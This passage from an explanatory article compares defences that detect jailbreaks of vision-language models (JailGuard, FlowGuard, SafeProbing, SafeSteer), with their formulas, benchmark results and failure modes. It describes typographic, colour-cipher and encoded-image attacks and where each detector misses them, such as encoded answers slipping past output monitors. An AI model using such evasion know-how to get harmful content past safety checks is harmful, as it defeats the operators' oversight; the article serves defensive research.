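5. It compares the lists and flags the input if the difference between any two reaches a threshold.

The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical lists:

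D(Q_i ‖ Q_j) = Σ_k Q_i(k) × log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k))

Suppose there are three copies. If every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence is about 0.004, well below JailGuard's threshold of 0.025 for pictures. If the first two answers still agree but the third has a similarity of only 0.3 to each of them, the largest divergence is 0.64 and JailGuard flags the input. It also flags any input whose answers all contain refusal words, because matching refusals would otherwise look consistent and therefore safe.

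Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 with 400 image attacks, half of them typographic, and 600 harmless inputs. JailGuard classified 82.9% of the inputs correctly, compared with the 60% that a detector would get by flagging nothing. Every attack had succeeded against MiniGPT-4, so the test left out harmful requests that the model would refuse.

### Why JailGuard failed on Qwen2.5-VL

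Hua and colleagues ran JailGuard on their mix of typed and image inputs. Its AUROC was 0.778 with LLaVA-1.6 but 0.440, worse than guessing, with Qwen2.5-VL. Recall fell from 86% to 64%, and the false positive rate rose from 35% to 52%.

Many harmful requests scored too low because Qwen2.5-VL responded to all the copies of a request in the same way. It refused some requests almost every time, which is safe but produces little divergence. It complied with others every time, and JailGuard classified them as safe because the responses were consistent. In one FigStep example, a refusal and a harmful answer began with the same long apology, so their vectors were similar.

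Some harmless inputs scored too high because rotating a photograph can change the correct answer, or at least the model's guess. When a user asked for the text of a blurry CAPTCHA, the model gave different letters each time. With answers that short, changing one word greatly changes the similarity.

Hua and colleagues warn that their settings may not have been the best, and JailGuard's developers recommend tuning it for each model. Gentler alterations might raise the AUROC. The description of the retested version also doesn't mention the rule for unanimous refusals, which would have caught some requests that the VLM refused.

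Typographic images are hard for this method even with good settings. A VLM that can read large, clear letters will usually still read them after a slight blur, so an attack that works once may work on every copy. This happened often with FigStep on LLaVA.

### Comparing the picture with the typed text

FlowGuard, published in July 2026, looks for inconsistency inside a single request. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, run the VLM on the typed text alone, on the picture with the instruction "Describe this image", and on the original combination. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer. With P_t, P_v and P_both for the three sets of probabilities, FlowGuard calculates

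U_v = D(P_both ‖ P_t)

U_t = D(P_both ‖ P_v)

R = 1 − JSD(P_t, P_v)

S = (H(P_t) + H(P_v)) / 2 − H(P_both)

U_v measures how far adding the picture moves the prediction from the one based on text alone, and U_t measures how far adding the text moves it from the one based on the picture alone. R measures how well the two single-input predictions agree, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric version of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so S is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is on average with one.

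These invented examples have only two possible first tokens. The first three rows give their probabilities, and the rest are in bits.

| | Picture and text agree | Picture and text conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Picture alone | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Both together | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| U_v | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| U_t | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| R | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| S | 0.39 | −0.53 |

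An isolation forest then flags inputs whose four numbers are unusual, meaning that only a few random splits are needed to separate them from the training data. It was trained on 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs and no attacks, which seems to have helped. A classifier trained on the same four numbers with labelled attacks reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the benchmark it was trained on, but only 0.612 and 0.558 on two others. The isolation forest scored between 0.878 and 0.915 on all three.

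The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. In the colour cipher, colours in the picture stand for missing words, so the model needs both the picture and the text to recover the request.

| Model | Typed attacks | FigStep | Colour cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no defence | 53.7 | 83.6 | 93.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.3 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.6 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
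| Gemma-3-4B | 11.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with an image encoder | 10.2 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.2 | 7.8 | 11.3 |

FlowGuard's results vary much less between models and input types than JailGuard's, though each model had its own isolation forest. FlowGuard flags about 91% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA, assuming the attacks it misses succeed as often as they would without a defence. It also works reasonably well on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model that provides only the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens.

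Yeon and colleagues report that FlowGuard's default setting flags 2.4% of benign inputs and lets 8.2% of attacks succeed, but this is not quite consistent with their results at other thresholds. A threshold that flagged 1.3% of benign inputs let 11.4% of attacks succeed, and one that flagged 5.2% let 9.5% succeed. The default differs only in its threshold, so its attack success rate should fall between those two. FlowGuard's real trade-off may therefore be slightly worse than reported.

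### Typographic images, documents and screenshots

A typographic image often comes with harmless typed text, such as "Read the text." According to Yeon and colleagues, the typed text alone leaves the answer uncertain and the image determines it, so U_v is high and R is low.

Many harmless requests should have the same pattern. A user might upload an invoice and type "Summarise this", or send the wine-stain question as a picture and type "Answer the question in the image." In both cases, nearly all the content is in the picture. The inconsistency may therefore show where the content is but little about whether it is harmful. The picture-only run may not help much either, because a model describing a picture of text will probably begin with a word like "The" whatever the text says.

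The benign tests used everyday photographs, pictures taken by blind people, harmless requests that sound sensitive, and safe picture-text pairs. None was a collection of documents or screenshots, so the 2.4% could greatly underestimate the rate for an office assistant.

Adding invoices and screenshots to the benign training data would probably reduce false alarms on them. But the isolation forest would then also score a high U_v as normal, so some typographic attacks might go undetected.

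Documents could cause a different problem for JailGuard. If a user asks for the total on a receipt, a blurred or rotated copy may produce a different number. A summary of a long report would probably change less from copy to copy.

### Checking the answer while the model writes it

In Meta's test, Llama Guard 3 Vision was much better at catching harmful answers than harmful requests. Checking answers has a further advantage when the request arrives as a QR code or base64 in a picture. The VLM must have decoded the request to give a harmful answer in plain language, so a monitor that checks the answer doesn't need to decode anything. It also doesn't need an accurate transcript of the picture, unlike a guard that screens transcribed requests.

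Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, published a method of this kind in January 2026. They had noticed that models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer, which suggests that they can recognise the harm even when they don't refuse. Their method, SafeProbing, pauses at random points in the answer, adds the words "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees these added words. The score is

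L = −(1/n) × Σ_i log P(w_i | conversation so far, added words, w_1 … w_(i−1))

Here w_1 to w_n are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low score means the phrase fits the answer. SafeProbing stops the answer if any score falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. A copy of the model with some extra training computes the scores, while the original writes the answer.

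The timing of the check matters a lot. In one harmful answer, the score was 4.37 after the introduction, 0.07 in the middle and 5.29 at the end, after the model had closed with advice on prevention, so a check at the end would have missed the harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful typed requests that ended safely with Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, under three attacks.

| Checks | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
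|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Only after the answer | 28.8 | 33.1 | 61.5 |
| At 5% of tokens | 93.1 | 81.5 | 93.3 |
| At 20% of tokens | 96.0 | 87.9 | 95.6 |

DRA is the closest of these to an encoded image, because it disguises a request and gets the model to reconstruct it. Late checks were stronger on Mistral-7B, where a single check after the answer already brought the three figures to between 76% and 91%.

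SafeProbing wrongly stopped 18 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (7%) with Qwen2.5 and 11 (4%) with Mistral.

### SafeProbing with images

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on three VLMs, without the extra training. They report the distribution of each answer's lowest score, but no detection or false positive rates. These are the results for FigStep and benign inputs:

| Backbone | FigStep, mean | FigStep, 90% are below | Benign, mean | Benign, 10% are below |
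|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.48 | 1.96 | 3.70 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.70 | 3.75 | 4.74 | 3.91 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 1.67 | 4.30 | 5.93 | 4.91 |

A threshold at the value in the last column would flag 10% of benign inputs and more than 90% of FigStep attacks on every backbone. That is encouraging for a method whose signal comes from text, but the results don't cover false positive rates of 1% or less.

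The threshold of 2.0 from the text tests would catch at least 90% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA and fewer on the other two backbones, though some of the high-scoring answers may not have been harmful. Catching 90% on GLM requires a threshold of 4.30, which would flag more than 90% of benign inputs on LLaVA. SafeProbing therefore needs calibration for each backbone, as hidden-state detectors do.

The image tests didn't include encoded images, and Zhao and colleagues don't say where the benign inputs came from. Documents might raise more false alarms than photographs here too. For example, a summary of a court judgment describes illegal acts, so the model might give "illegal and unethical" a high probability as the next words. The phrase may also fit some harms poorly, such as dangerous medical advice that breaks no law.

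### What the first few words reveal

In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) studied the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL during the answer. They plotted the final layer for 200 harmless inputs from MM-Vet and 200 harmful ones from MM-SafetyBench. The two groups were clearly separated before the first word and for the first few tokens, but the separation became less clear towards the end of the answer. Harmful requests that put the harm in a generated picture were closer to the harmless group than typed harmful requests were.

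SafeProbing's signal, by contrast, was strongest in the middle of the answer. The two methods probably measure different things. In the SafeSteer plots, harmful answers were closer to the harmless side than refusals were, so the early signal may partly reflect whether the model has started to refuse. SafeProbing queries the model about the text it has already written. If a VLM needs several sentences to decode a picture, the first few words may not show harm yet, and a later check has a better chance of detecting it.

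SafeSteer uses the early signal to change the answer and does not output a separate verdict. At each step, a small classifier ranks the most likely next tokens by safety, and the model samples from them according to that ranking. If SafeSteer classifies an input as harmful, it also adjusts the hidden states using the average difference between harmful content shown in images and harmful content typed as text. The table shows percentages before and after applying SafeSteer.

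| Model | FigStep attack success | Safe inputs refused | MM-Vet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8 → 23.4 | 15.8 → 14.0 | 31.0 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.2 → 1.8 | 21.3 → 15.4 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.6 → 0.6 | 22.2 → 11.3 | 46.6 → 56.0 |

The gain on the two Qwen models is large, and none of the harmful examples came from FigStep. LLaVA improved much less. Zeng and colleagues point out that SafeSteer can only choose from the model's likeliest tokens, so it corrects the answer slowly if none of them leads to a safe one. This will happen more often in a model with weak safety training.

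Defences don't usually make a model refuse fewer safe inputs. The refusal count relies on phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the drop could come from refusals that were worded differently. MM-Vet has only 218 questions and appears to have supplied the classifier's 200 harmless examples, so it isn't an independent check of usefulness.

### Later detection, cost and encoded answers

A check during the answer can stop harmful text only after the model has begun to write it. If SafeProbing checks 5% of tokens, the average gap between checks is about 20 tokens, enough for a sentence. A service that streams its answers could hold back the last few sentences until they pass the check, which would add a short delay. FlowGuard avoids this problem because it finishes before the VLM's answer begins.

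The methods also differ in how much they slow the system down. JailGuard has the VLM write eight answers to each request. FlowGuard's three runs took about 1.3 seconds per input. SafeProbing made answers take 12% longer when it ran checks at 5% of tokens and 48% longer when it ran them at 20%. SafeSteer lowered generation speed by about 5%. Most of the added time goes to harmless requests because they make up most of the traffic.

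Frequent checks can also cause more false alarms, since a single low score stops the answer. Suppose each check of a harmless answer has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. A 500-token answer would have a 2.5% chance of being stopped with checks at 5% of tokens, and a 9.5% chance at 20%. Real checks of the same answer overlap a lot, so the increase would be smaller, but an operator should still measure false alarms on answers of the length users get.

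Monitoring the answer loses much of its advantage if the answer is encoded too. A user might ask for the reply in base64, and a guard that can't decode it would have the same problem as with an encoded request. SafeProbing might do better because the model that wrote the encoded text also judges it, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. In one of their examples, the score still fell from 8.63 to 0.37 when the model put a harmful answer in a LaTeX table, but the words in such a table are still ordinary English. An operator can decode base64 automatically before checking the answer. If the user makes up a code in the conversation, the VLM itself may have to decode the answer first.
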